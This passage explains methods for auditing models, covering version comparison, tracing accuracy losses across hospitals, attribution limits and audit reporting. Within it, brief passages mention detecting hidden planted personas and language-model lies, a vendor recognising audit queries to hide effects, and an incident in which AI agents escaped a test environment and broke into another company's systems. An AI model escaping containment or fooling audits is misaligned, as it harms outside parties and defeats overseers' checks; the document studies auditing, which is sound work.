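Chatbots and similar language models write long answers, so a shortcut or other unwanted habit can appear in many forms. An auditor who has two versions of a model can look for differences between them without knowing what to expect. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for doing this. An intervention is any change made to the model between the two versions, such as further training or an edit to a fact it had learned.

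The method sorts a large set of prompts into groups by topic and has both versions answer each prompt. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes one hypothesis about how the versions differ. Another language model then tests the hypothesis on prompts from the same group that weren't used to write it. This second model is shown one answer at a time, isn't told which version wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 which version the answer fits better under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the ratings will separate the two versions. The method keeps a hypothesis only if a statistical test, corrected for the number of hypotheses, confirms the separation.

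The held-out test is important because a language model can almost always describe some difference between two sets of text, and that difference may not hold on new examples. The same is true of a difference that a person notices after reading a few dozen answers, such as one version sounding more cautious.

Pope and colleagues tested the method by comparing one of Google's Gemini models with a copy that had a hidden instruction to adopt a persona, such as a particular attitude or interest. They ran this test four times for each of 36 personas, using prompts about other topics to search for differences. In every run, at least one confirmed hypothesis described the planted persona, as judged by another language model whose judgements agreed well with people's. On average, 65% of the prompt groups led to such a hypothesis. The confirmed hypotheses separated the two versions with an average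 AUROC of 0.94 on prompts from the same group and 0.88 on prompts from other groups.

Real changes were harder to detect than these personas. Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained extensively on worked-out reasoning. With 135 groups of prompts, the method confirmed an average of 108 hypotheses, with an average AUROC of 0.74. For a model with edited facts, it confirmed 41, with an AUROC of 0.63, which means the difference is statistically detectable but barely visible in any one answer.

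This method only observes the outputs of the two versions. It would suit a company whose vendor has just updated a model, since the old version serves as the control. But it can't find a shortcut that both versions share, because the shortcut would affect their answers equally. A confirmed hypothesis describes how the answers changed, but not which feature of the prompt caused the change. To find that feature, the auditor would have to edit the prompts, much as UNMASK edits sentences.

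### When a search finds nothing

UNMASK proposed 95 patterns for one part of RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, and none passed the statistical filter. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the data may contain no surface patterns, or may contain patterns that UNMASK can't express as rules. The same uncertainty applies to any search that finds nothing.

The way to reduce it is to run the same search on models with planted shortcuts and count how many it finds. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has a certain kind of shortcut, and let s be the share of planted shortcuts of that kind that the search finds. If the search never reports a shortcut that isn't there, the probability after an empty search is

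$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

Suppose that, before the search, the probability that the model relies on an unnamed shortcut is 50%. If the search finds 90% of the planted shortcuts, an empty result lowers that probability to 9%. If it finds only 30%, the probability is still 41%. The auditor also needs to plant enough shortcuts to estimate the search's success rate. Even if the search finds ten out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for that rate extends down to 69%.

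The planted shortcuts have to be about as strong as the ones that would worry the auditor. The models that Adebayo and colleagues called spurious changed more than 85% of their other predictions when the mark appeared. A tool that exposes such a model might miss one that changes 10% of its predictions, which could still harm many patients. Similarly, the seven-alarm rule in ShortKit-ML detects strong shifts in the embeddings but missed the shift of 0.2, so an empty result is little evidence that weak shifts are absent.

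Planted shortcuts have to be about as easy to see or describe as the real ones the search is meant to find. Finding every planted hospital tag shows that a search can find small, sharply defined objects, but it may still miss a blurred background. A search that relies on verbal descriptions may miss anything without a common name.

An auditor can plant a shortcut without retraining the model. In their audit of stroke models, Liu and Yang added an amount to the model's output for certain patients. An auditor could do the same with an image classifier by raising its score for a class whenever a picture contains a tag. The combination behaves like a model with that shortcut to anyone who sends it queries, while the original parameters stay the same. This can test a search like UNBOX, which uses only the outputs, but not a search through embeddings or attention heads, because the planted change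 never passes through them. To test a search through embeddings, the auditor can shift the numbers in them directly, as Cajas and colleagues did. Testing a search through attention heads would probably require training a comparable model on data that contain the shortcut.

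## Tracing a loss of performance to its causes

An auditor can also look for the features behind a loss of performance that has already happened. With records from both hospitals, the auditor can estimate how much of the readmission model's 26-point drop in accuracy came from differences between the hospitals' patients and how much came from similar patients having different outcomes.

### Dividing the loss in two

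Let L₀(x) be the model's average error on home patients with record x, and L₁(x) its average error on partner patients with the same record. Let E₀ and E₁ be averages over each hospital's patients. The increase in error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_1[L_1(X)] - \mathbb{E}_0[L_0(X)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[L_0(X)] - \mathbb{E}_0[L_0(X)]}_{\text{changed mix of inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[L_1(X) - L_0(X)]}_{\text{changed outcomes for the same inputs}}$$

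The mix term applies the home hospital's error rates to the partner's patients, so an auditor can estimate it with outcomes from the home hospital and only inputs from the partner. The other term measures the effect of a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, and estimating it requires outcomes from both hospitals. The auditor can therefore estimate the effect of the mix before the partner knows which patients have returned, but has to wait for those outcomes to estimate the other term.

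Suppose the patients fall into two groups. At first, group 2 makes up 20% of patients, and the model is wrong for 5% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. Later, group 2 makes up 50% of patients, and the model is wrong for 30% of group 2 and still 5% of group 1. The table combines each mix of patients, old and new, with each set of error rates.

| Share of patients in group 2 | Error in groups 1 and 2 | Total error |
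|---|---|---|
| 20% (old) | 5% and 20% (old) | 8% |
| 50% (new) | 5% and 20% (old) | 12.5% |
| 20% (old) | 5% and 30% (new) | 10% |
| 50% (new) | 5% and 30% (new) | 17.5% |

Total error rises by 9.5 points. The formula changes the mix first, which takes the error from 8% to 12.5%, so the mix accounts for 4.5 points and the changed relationship for 5. If the auditor changes the error rates first, the relationship accounts for only 2 points and the mix for 7.5. The results differ by 3 points because group 2's share grew by 30 percentage points and its error rate rose by 10 points, and 30% of 10 is 3. Neither change alone would have caused those 3 points. Both orders are valid, but here they give different answers about which cause was larger.

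The formula also breaks down if the home hospital never treated some of the partner's patients. If it had no children, for example, nobody could say how often the model would have been wrong about children there. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare outcomes only where the two sets of inputs overlap. They define a shared population, in which a record is common only if it is common at both sites:

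$$s(x) \propto \frac{p_0(x)\,p_1(x)}{p_0(x) + p_1(x)}$$

Here p₀ and p₁ are the frequencies of a record at the two sites. The loss then has three parts: moving from the home patients to the shared population, changing the outcomes within that population, and moving on to the partner's patients. In the example with two groups, group 2 makes up 31.7% of the shared population. The three parts are 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6 points, which sum to 9.5 before rounding and give a third division of the same loss. The last part uses the partner's error rates, so it can include some of the effect of a changed relationship.

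To estimate these parts, the auditor trains a separate classifier to tell which site a record came from, then gives more weight to records that the classifier can't confidently assign to either site. The method needs outcomes from both sites, but only enough to evaluate a model, not to train one.

A large relationship term can come from a missing variable rather than a shortcut. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who had a job, and deliberately left out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed much of the loss to a changed relationship, because people with the same recorded characteristics tended to differ in education between the two states. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland.

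Cai and colleagues also applied the method to the internal features of networks that classify satellite images. They compared an ordinary network with one trained to make those features hard to tell apart between old and new images. The second network lost less performance from changes in the features but more from a changed relationship between the features and the labels, and it was no more accurate on new images. A model can therefore have features that look similar across image sources and still fail on a new source.

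### SHIFT: which patients, then which variables

When a readmission model is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another, the small average loss may hide a much larger loss for some patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage method called SHIFT for finding such patients and explaining why the model became worse for them.

The first stage looks for a subgroup A in which either kind of change raises the error by more than a tolerance τ:

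$$\mathbb{E}_1[L_0 \mid X \in A] - \mathbb{E}_0[L_0 \mid X \in A] > \tau \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{E}_1[L_1 - L_0 \mid X \in A] > \tau$$

The auditor sets τ and the smallest subgroup of interest in advance, so the test ignores trivial changes. SHIFT uses one part of the data to find a promising subgroup and the rest to test it. Otherwise, it could pick out patients for whom the model made more errors only by chance.

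If the first stage finds a subgroup, the second looks for a few variables that could explain its loss. For a changed mix, each candidate explanation assumes that the chosen variables changed in frequency but the other variables still depend on them as before. For a changed relationship, each candidate assumes that a patient's new risk depends only on the old risk and the chosen variables. SHIFT keeps a candidate unless the data show that it leaves more than τ of the loss unexplained in some subgroup.

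A statistical test usually lists a variable only when the data provide strong evidence for it, but SHIFT keeps every candidate that the data don't reject. A small sample can therefore leave a long list, because it provides too little evidence to reject anything. With enough data, SHIFT wrongly discards the true explanation at most 5% of the time, if it was among the candidates. A person then has to investigate the variables that remain.

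In simulations with 8,000 records per site, the first stage detected a changed relationship in one subgroup 56% of the time, compared with 26% for the better of two standard tests. For a changed mix, the rates were 94% and 46%. In another simulation, two variables had shifted but the model used only one. SHIFT flagged only the variable the model used, while three tests for input shifts flagged both.

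Singh and colleagues also studied a real readmission model, trained at an academic hospital and tested at one that serves mainly poorer patients. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. SHIFT's leading explanation for both kinds of change was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals' data came from extraction procedures that counted these visits differently. After they corrected this, the changed mix no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. Past emergency visits are a sensible predictor of readmission, so a search for shortcuts might well have missed them.

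Different methods can attribute the same loss of performance to different causes. A model that predicts public health insurance coverage, trained on census data from Nebraska, lost 13.7 points of accuracy in Louisiana. SHIFT attributed the loss to demographic variables, while another method flagged only variables about employment. Singh and colleagues then updated the model using each explanation. Its AUROC in Louisiana rose from 0.692 to 0.748 with SHIFT's explanation and to 0.730 with the other method's. The confidence intervals of the two updated models overlapped, so this is only weak evidence that SHIFT's explanation was better.

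### SGShift: the smallest correction that restores performance

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look only for changed relationships. Their method, SGShift, leaves the old model as it is and fits a correction to labelled data from the new site:

$$g\big(\mathbb{E}_1[Y \mid X]\big) = h(X) + \sum_j \delta_j X_j$$

Here h(X) is the old model's output, and g converts the expected outcome to the same scale, such as log-odds. The fitting procedure penalises the total size of the corrections δ, so most of them become exactly zero. The features with non-zero corrections are those whose relationship to the outcome may have changed.

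In the readmission example without recorded severity, weekend patients have a 34% risk of readmission at the home hospital and an 18% risk at the partner. The correction for weekend admission would subtract 0.85 from the log-odds, which turns 34% into 18%. Weekday predictions would need no correction.

The old model may also have fitted the data from its own hospital badly. SGShift would then wrongly attribute those existing errors to the change of site. A second version of the method fits one correction for both sites and another for the new site only, and lists only the features in the second correction. This works if the model's original errors are similar at both sites.

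A third version uses knockoffs to limit false discoveries. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. The copies have the same pattern of correlations as the originals, but SGShift creates them without looking at the outcomes, so they carry no extra information about what changed. SGShift fits corrections to the originals and copies together and computes a score for each feature:

$$W_j = |\delta_j| - |\tilde\delta_j|$$

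The second term is the size of the copy's correction. If a feature's relationship to the outcome hasn't changed, its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. SGShift lists the features with a score of at least t, choosing the smallest t for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

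If 20 features score above t and one scores below −t, the estimated share of false discoveries is 2/20, or 10%. SGShift repeats this with many sets of copies and combines the results. The guarantee depends on the copies accurately reproducing the correlations between features, which is hard with messy hospital data.

Lyu and colleagues tested SGShift on three medical datasets covering diabetes readmissions, COVID-19 hospitalisations and the hospital costs of seriously ill patients. They replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones so that they could change the effects of randomly chosen features and know which ones had changed. The table shows the results of the knockoff version when only a few features' effects had changed. "Same type" means that the audited model was the same type as the model that generated the outcomes.

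| Data | False discoveries, same type | Changed features found, same type | False discoveries, different type | Changed features found, different type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0% | 75% | 1% | 74% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 50% | 5% | 21% |
| Hospital costs | 3% | 92% | 5% | 91% |

The features on the list had nearly always changed, but in the diabetes data the list missed between half and four fifths of the changed features. When more than 60% of the features had changed, false discoveries rose to as much as 15%. SGShift still ranked features better than three simpler methods. When few features had changed, it placed a random changed feature above a random unchanged one 86% to 99% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% for the best alternative in each case. With only 100 labelled cases from the new site, it found over half of the changed features in the hospital-cost data, if the auditor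 accepted false alarms on 5% of the unchanged ones.

With the real outcomes, correcting fewer than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance in all three datasets. Reweighting patients to account for a change in their mix recovered at most 15%, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that the mix alone can't explain the losses. But they suspect the samples were too small for reweighting to work well, so the mix may have mattered more than this comparison suggests.

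The COVID-19 data also show why a feature on the list need not be a shortcut. When the Omicron variant arrived, the largest change was a weaker link between respiratory failure and hospital admission, probably because Omicron infects the lungs less readily than earlier variants. Respiratory failure is still a good medical reason to expect an admission, and a model that relied on it had learned something true about the disease those earlier variants caused.

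### Disagreement between models before outcomes arrive

SHIFT and SGShift both need outcomes from the new site or period, which arrive with a delay. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alarm called D3M to use in the meantime. D3M compares versions of a model that all fit the training data. If they disagree more about new patients than about earlier ones, the training data probably left more room for error on the new patients.

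1. The developer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each record instead of a single score.
2. The auditor takes a sample of home records that the developer held back from training and draws many sets of predictions from those ranges. For each set, the auditor computes the share of records on which it differs from the model's main prediction, and keeps the highest share.
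3. The auditor repeats this with many samples to learn how much disagreement is normal.
4. In use, the auditor does the same with a batch of new records and raises an alarm if the disagreement exceeds, say, 90% of the normal values.

For a batch of m records, the monitored number is

$$\phi = \max_k \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{(k)} \ne \bar y_i\big]$$

where ŷ is the prediction for record i in set k, and ȳ is the main prediction.

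Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where models are known to do worse on the new data, and set the false alarm rate at 10%. The table compares D3M's detection rates with those of Detectron, an earlier method that also uses disagreement.

| Data | D3M, 10 records | D3M, 50 records | Detectron, 10 records | Detectron, 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease at other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
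| A new version of a photo collection | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

D3M was usually somewhat less sensitive with 50 records, and its results varied a lot. For heart disease, the detection rate with 50 records had a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs. D3M is more practical, though, because it only runs the existing model, while Detectron needs the original training data and has to fine-tune models during every check.

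A good alarm should also stay silent when a shift doesn't hurt performance. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with increasing numbers of older patients. Performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the change.

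But the theory behind D3M assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. As *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes, nobody can detect such a change from unlabeled new data. If the partner's records looked just like the home hospital's but weekend patients no longer returned more often, D3M would find a normal level of disagreement while the predictions got worse. The versions also share every layer except the last, so they may all rely on the same shortcut and make the same mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues prove that even when the relationship stays the same, D3M has little power if the highest possible disagreement on the new data is no greater than on the old. They expect this to happen more often when the original model is inaccurate.

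An auditor can use D3M without retraining only if the developer built the model with the special last layer.

### When importance rankings change

A hospital can also monitor which features matter most to the predictions, since this doesn't require outcomes either. In *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes how its SageMaker service does this. The service ranks the features by importance in the training data and again in live data, then compares the rankings. The score is

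$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here a(f) is the importance of feature f in the training data, fᵢ is the feature ranked i-th in the training data, and f′ᵢ is the one ranked i-th in the live data. Identical rankings score 1, and SageMaker raises an alert when the score falls below 0.90. AWS closed the monitoring product to new customers in July 2026, but existing customers can still use it.

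AWS gives the example of a college admissions model:

| Feature | Importance in training data | Importance in live data |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The ranking has reversed, so the top of the fraction is 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2, or 0.715. The bottom is 0.70/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2, or 1.040. The score is 0.69, which triggers an alert. But if only the SAT score and the grade average had swapped places, the score would have been 0.93, with no alert. The formula also ignores the size of the live values, so a feature could become far more important without changing the score if the order stayed the same.

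An alert can occur even if the model hasn't changed. For example, a fixed model might predict 2x₁ + x₂ from two features that are unrelated and vary equally in the training data. The average size of a feature's SHAP value is proportional to its weight times its spread, so x₁ is twice as important as x₂. If x₂ later varies three times as much, it becomes 1.5 times as important as x₁, so the ranking reverses and the score falls to 0.86. The predictions would still be perfect if the outcome really equals 2x₁ + x₂. A change in the correlation between inputs can also alter a fixed model's SHAP values, as in the simulation by Mougan and colleagues.

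Like the NSR, importance rankings can miss a shortcut that has stopped working. For example, they can miss the day of admission when both hospitals admit the same share of their patients at weekends.

Importance drift is more useful once people know something is wrong. In *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI*, Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues (2024) describe how Meta uses it to find corrupted inputs in advertising models, which can have thousands of features. Engineers run one saved copy of a model on data from before and during an anomaly, so any change in importance must come from the data. In 11 test cases, 10 of them simulated, the 30 features whose importance had changed most included 15 of the 22 corrupted ones. Ranking features by changes in their correlation with the predictions found 7 of 20. But when the team used importance drift as a continuous alarm, many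 alerts were unrelated to corrupted features.

### Comparing two versions of a model

When a vendor updates a model, the hospital needs to know whether the new version relies on different features. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, run both versions on the same records and subtract one set of importance values from the other:

$$\Delta\phi_j(x) = \phi_j^{B}(x) - \phi_j^{A}(x)$$

A and B are the old and new versions of the model. Each value is the drop in a version's score for a chosen class when one feature is replaced with a typical value from the training data. Both versions receive identical inputs, so any difference between their values must come from the models. With SageMaker's score, by contrast, the model stays fixed while the data change. A hospital that updates its model and starts receiving different patients in the same month should therefore run both versions on one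 fixed set of records before it interprets any drift.

Hemmat and Fatemi compared 45 pairs of models on three small public datasets. In five pairs, the ten most important features were the same before and after the update. Some of these pairs differed only in how a nearest-neighbour model searched for similar cases. That shouldn't affect its predictions, so these pairs mainly check that the method doesn't report differences where there are none. Larger changes, such as deeper decision trees, shifted importance between features.

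Delta-Audit's values for individual features would add up to the change in the model's score if they fully explained an update. For random forests, the absolute changes in importance added up to 36.2 on average, but the sum of the signed changes missed the actual change in score by 29.6. Replacing one feature at a time can't properly divide up an effect that depends on several features together. Delta-Audit can therefore show that an update changed how a model relies on its features, but the auditor should confirm which features are involved by changing them together as well as separately.

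### Explained losses and hidden shortcuts

By tracing a loss of performance, an auditor can decide which features to examine first, because the trace starts from harm that has already occurred. But SHIFT and SGShift examine how a model's errors changed, not how its predictions respond to a feature, so SGShift can flag a feature that the model never used. Suppose a readmission model ignores the day of admission, and poor weekend care at the partner hospital causes more patients to return. The model then underestimates the risk for weekend admissions, and SGShift flags the day of admission because it uses that feature to correct the predictions.

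The table compares this case with three others, assuming that the records leave out severity and that there is plenty of data. The reliance test changes one feature's value, such as by swapping Saturday for Tuesday.

| Situation | Reliance found by the swap? | Loss at the partner? | Feature flagged by tracing the loss? | Shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the day, and the partner's triage is the same all week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
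| The model ignores the day, and the partner's weekend care is worse | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model uses emergency visits, and the partner counts them differently | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model uses the day, and the partner has the same weekend triage as the home hospital | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Swapping the day lets the auditor tell apart the first two cases, which look the same from the errors alone. It can't distinguish the shortcut from the miscounted visits, because the model relies on the feature in both. To tell those apart, the auditor has to find out how each hospital produced its data, as Singh and colleagues did. In the last case, there is no loss to trace until the partner changes its triage.

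## What an audit must state before it can be trusted

An audit can be correct and still mislead its readers. For example, a good result at a partner hospital may depend on a triage policy that the reader has never heard of. An audit report should therefore state nine things, each of which prevents a particular mistake:

1. The model version and the auditor's access to it. If the vendor replaces the model in March, an audit from January describes a model that nobody uses any more.
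2. Who judged the feature spurious, and on what grounds. An analyst who has never seen the wards may dismiss the day of admission because it has no medical content. If weekend care really is worse, removing the day's influence would make the model underestimate the risk for those patients.
3. Which environments the auditor compared. Two hospitals with the same weekend triage have the same link between day and readmission, so comparing only those two will make the link look stable.
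4. What the auditor assumed to be the same everywhere. If only one hospital counts planned returns for chemotherapy as readmissions, an auditor who assumes a single definition will blame the model for a difference in counting. Similarly, the ratio that Vlontzos and colleagues propose will flag severity of illness as spurious if one hospital simply has sicker patients.
5. Whether the altered inputs were realistic. Borgonovo and colleagues mention shuffled data that contain retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A model's response to a retired child is no guide to how it uses employment status in real people.
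6. Which controls the auditor used. Suppose a diagnosis changes when the auditor covers a hospital tag on an X-ray. Covering any other patch of the same size might have changed it too.
7. The smallest effect the test could detect. An auditor who edits 20 records and sees no change can't rule out that the model would respond to the same edit in one patient out of eight.
8. Which thresholds the auditor fixed in advance. If swapping the day moves the predicted risk by 1.8 percentage points, an auditor who picks the limit afterwards can choose 2 points and call the effect negligible, or 1 point and call it a fault.
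9. Which changes make a new audit necessary. The model may stay the same while the laboratory replaces its blood analyser, and nobody will know whether the old finding still holds.

Published evaluations often leave out much of this. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for reporting it, including the conditions that make a result obsolete, such as further fine-tuning or a new setting. The paper also scores 20 evaluation reports on general-purpose AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, for how fully they covered each topic. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, 0.56 for assumptions and 0.35 for access and resources. The lowest average, 0.15, was for how the evaluators were selected and paid. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, and audits of hospital models may score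 higher or lower.

### Why someone has to judge the feature

Experiments on a model can show that it relies on a feature, but not that the feature is spurious. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, give a general argument that explains why. It concerns scientists who train a model, explain it and then draw conclusions about nature:

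1. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens. To check this, people compare predictions with outcomes.
2. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. To check this, people compare the explanation with the model.
3. Neither check takes into account how the phenomenon works, meaning which causes and mechanisms produce the outcomes.
4. A model that works the way the phenomenon does and a model that reaches the same predictions by another route can therefore pass both checks equally well.
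5. So passing both checks doesn't justify a claim about how the phenomenon works, however strict the checks are.

Oh and Jin support the argument with three cases. The easiest to detect is a confound that no longer holds in data from elsewhere. For example, DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 detectors relied partly on laterality markers. The heat maps were faithful, but they highlighted the markers just as they did the lungs. To recognise the markers as spurious, the researchers had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look at.

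In the second case, the confound holds in every population that anyone can test. Suppose hospitals everywhere position infected patients differently from healthy ones. A model that looks at the lungs and a model that looks at posture could then make identical predictions on every available image, so external validation couldn't distinguish them. A single infected patient positioned like a healthy one would be enough to tell them apart, but by assumption, testing at more hospitals wouldn't turn one up. An auditor would have to create the case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way, and both require knowledge that the model can't supply.

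The third case is a model that agrees with the phenomenon everywhere and relies on nothing spurious. Suppose one program predicts tides by adding up waves fitted to old records, another simulates the moon's pull on the sea, and both are right about every tide. A faithful explanation of the first program would describe a sum of fitted waves, which isn't how the moon moves water, while a faithful explanation of the simulation would give a true account of tides. But the two checks would give the same results for both programs, so they can't justify believing the simulation's account.

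Oh and Jin say that building known causes into the model does not avoid the argument, because somebody must first supply the missing knowledge of what those causes are. But they accept that a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses about the world, if other evidence or theory supports taking them seriously.

A hospital may object that it doesn't need to know why patients return, only which ones will. Oh and Jin agree that a good track record is enough for prediction. If the model has been 88% accurate at its home hospital, the hospital has good reason to trust next week's predictions as long as its patients and routines stay the same.

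But that record covers only the conditions in which the hospital built it up. Using the model at a partner hospital where nobody has checked its predictions means assuming that the inputs are related to readmission in the same way there. Neither accuracy at the original hospital nor a faithful explanation supports that assumption. The partner can avoid it by testing the model on its own past patients. The objection also fails if the hospital wants to intervene, because moving Saturday admissions to Monday to reduce readmissions makes sense only if the day itself affects readmission.

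### Why an attribution score is not enough

Oh and Jin assume that the explanation is faithful, which is generous to attribution scores such as SHAP values. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined whether such scores can answer a simple question about one case: what would the prediction do if this feature changed a little? Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

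- Completeness: the scores for a case add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction for a set of comparison cases (the baseline).
- Linearity: if the model only adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's own function and values.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual input.

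The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be one that can vary continuously within a small range around its present value, and the baseline must include some values outside that range. Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof works for discrete features with many values. Second, the model must come from a family flexible enough to behave in any of the ways the auditor wants to tell apart within that range, and to be piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

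Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attribution scores satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Sensitivity here is the test's lowest chance of raising an alarm for any model that responds to the feature, and specificity is its lowest chance of staying silent for any model that doesn't. For a coin flip, the two add up to exactly 1, and the test here can do no better. So if it detects every responsive model with a probability of at least 90%, it must also raise false alarms about 90% of the time for some model that ignores small changes in the feature.

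The problem appears even in models with a single feature. Suppose two models predict readmission from age alone. Both give a 72-year-old a risk of 38%, and both predict 20% on average. Completeness requires age to account for the whole difference, so its score is 18 percentage points in both models. But the risk could be rising steeply at 72 in one model and be flat from 65 onwards in the other.

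Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst case in theory might be rare in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then compared the attribution scores with what happened when they changed a feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

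The theorem leaves several approaches open. Attribution works for linear models, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. An auditor can also query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random queries this takes if the model's output can't change faster than its input. By their formula, five queries give a 92% chance of detecting an output change of more than 1% when one feature moves by up to 5%. For ten features that move together, they estimate that it takes about 20,000 queries to get a chance above 90%.

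The day of admission is much easier to test because it has only seven values. Swapping in the other six days takes six queries per patient and shows exactly how that patient's prediction depends on the day. An audit report should therefore give the results of the swaps and use SHAP values only to choose which features to swap.

An audit can also score related features as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attribution fail, even for very simple functions, and that scoring whole groups can succeed. But scoring severity and the triage code together, like shuffling them together, wouldn't show whether a model relies on the code.

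### Access, data and computing power

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. To study this, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large the auditing network was.

| Task | Audited models | Benefit of more access | Benefit of more data and computing power |
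|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by up to 0.10 from either |
| Detect when a developer reports the response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | None with predictions alone; with more access, data help up to about 100 queries |
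| Detect lies by a language model | 4 language models | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one internal layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 with 30 times the data if the auditor sees no internal layers, and by 0.06 otherwise |

An auditor can measure the gap between groups from outputs alone, because the gap is a difference between average outputs. Detecting a manipulated response takes more than a yes-or-no output, because the simulated developer returned the model's real answer to a different but similar input, and the answer doesn't show which input produced it. The model's internal numbers do contain traces of the input.

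An auditor can test the effect of swapping the day of admission using only the model's predictions, provided they are genuine. But a vendor that recognised the audit's queries could return predictions that hide the effect, so auditors should report who ran the model. The classifiers in these two tasks had only five inputs, so the effects would probably differ in size in a hospital model.

An auditor should also say what cases a tool was developed on, because it may perform worse on others. With full access and the most data, the lie detectors' AUROC averaged 0.99 for the kind of lie they had learned from and 0.67 for other kinds. More training data sometimes lowered their AUROC for the other kinds.

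As an example of limited access, Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A reader who didn't know these limits might take the researchers' silence on a point as reassurance.

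Poor data can also reverse a conclusion. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one that predicts reoffending after release from prison and one that predicts public health insurance coverage. The auditor had to estimate how differently each model treated two racial groups. In one test, the reoffending model put Black people at a disadvantage of 7 percentage points, but more than 10% of the 1,000-record samples and 25% of the 500-record samples indicated that White people were the disadvantaged group.

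Missing columns caused a different error. When a model treated the groups very differently, querying it with records that lacked an important feature made the gap look smaller. Synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble real ones without exposing anyone's data, were worse. Those from one generator, PrivBayes, indicated equal treatment regardless of how the model actually treated the groups.

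Counts of right and wrong predictions for each group were much more dependable than synthetic records, even after Zaccour and colleagues added random noise to the counts to protect privacy. An auditor with a table of real totals could therefore reach a better conclusion than one with thousands of detailed synthetic records. Totals aren't enough for a reliance audit, because the auditor needs individual records to edit. So the report should say how many real records the auditor had, how the hospital selected them and which of the model's inputs were missing.

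### How much a negative result rules out

Suppose an auditor changes the day of admission in 300 patients' records, one edit per patient, and no prediction changes. If the model would respond to this edit in a share p of such patients, the probability of seeing no change in 300 independent edits is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

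The model could therefore still respond to the day in up to about 1% of such patients, or about 200 people a year at a hospital that discharges 20,000 similar patients annually. Dividing 3 by the number of edits gives nearly the same limit, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 edits with no change in the model's output.

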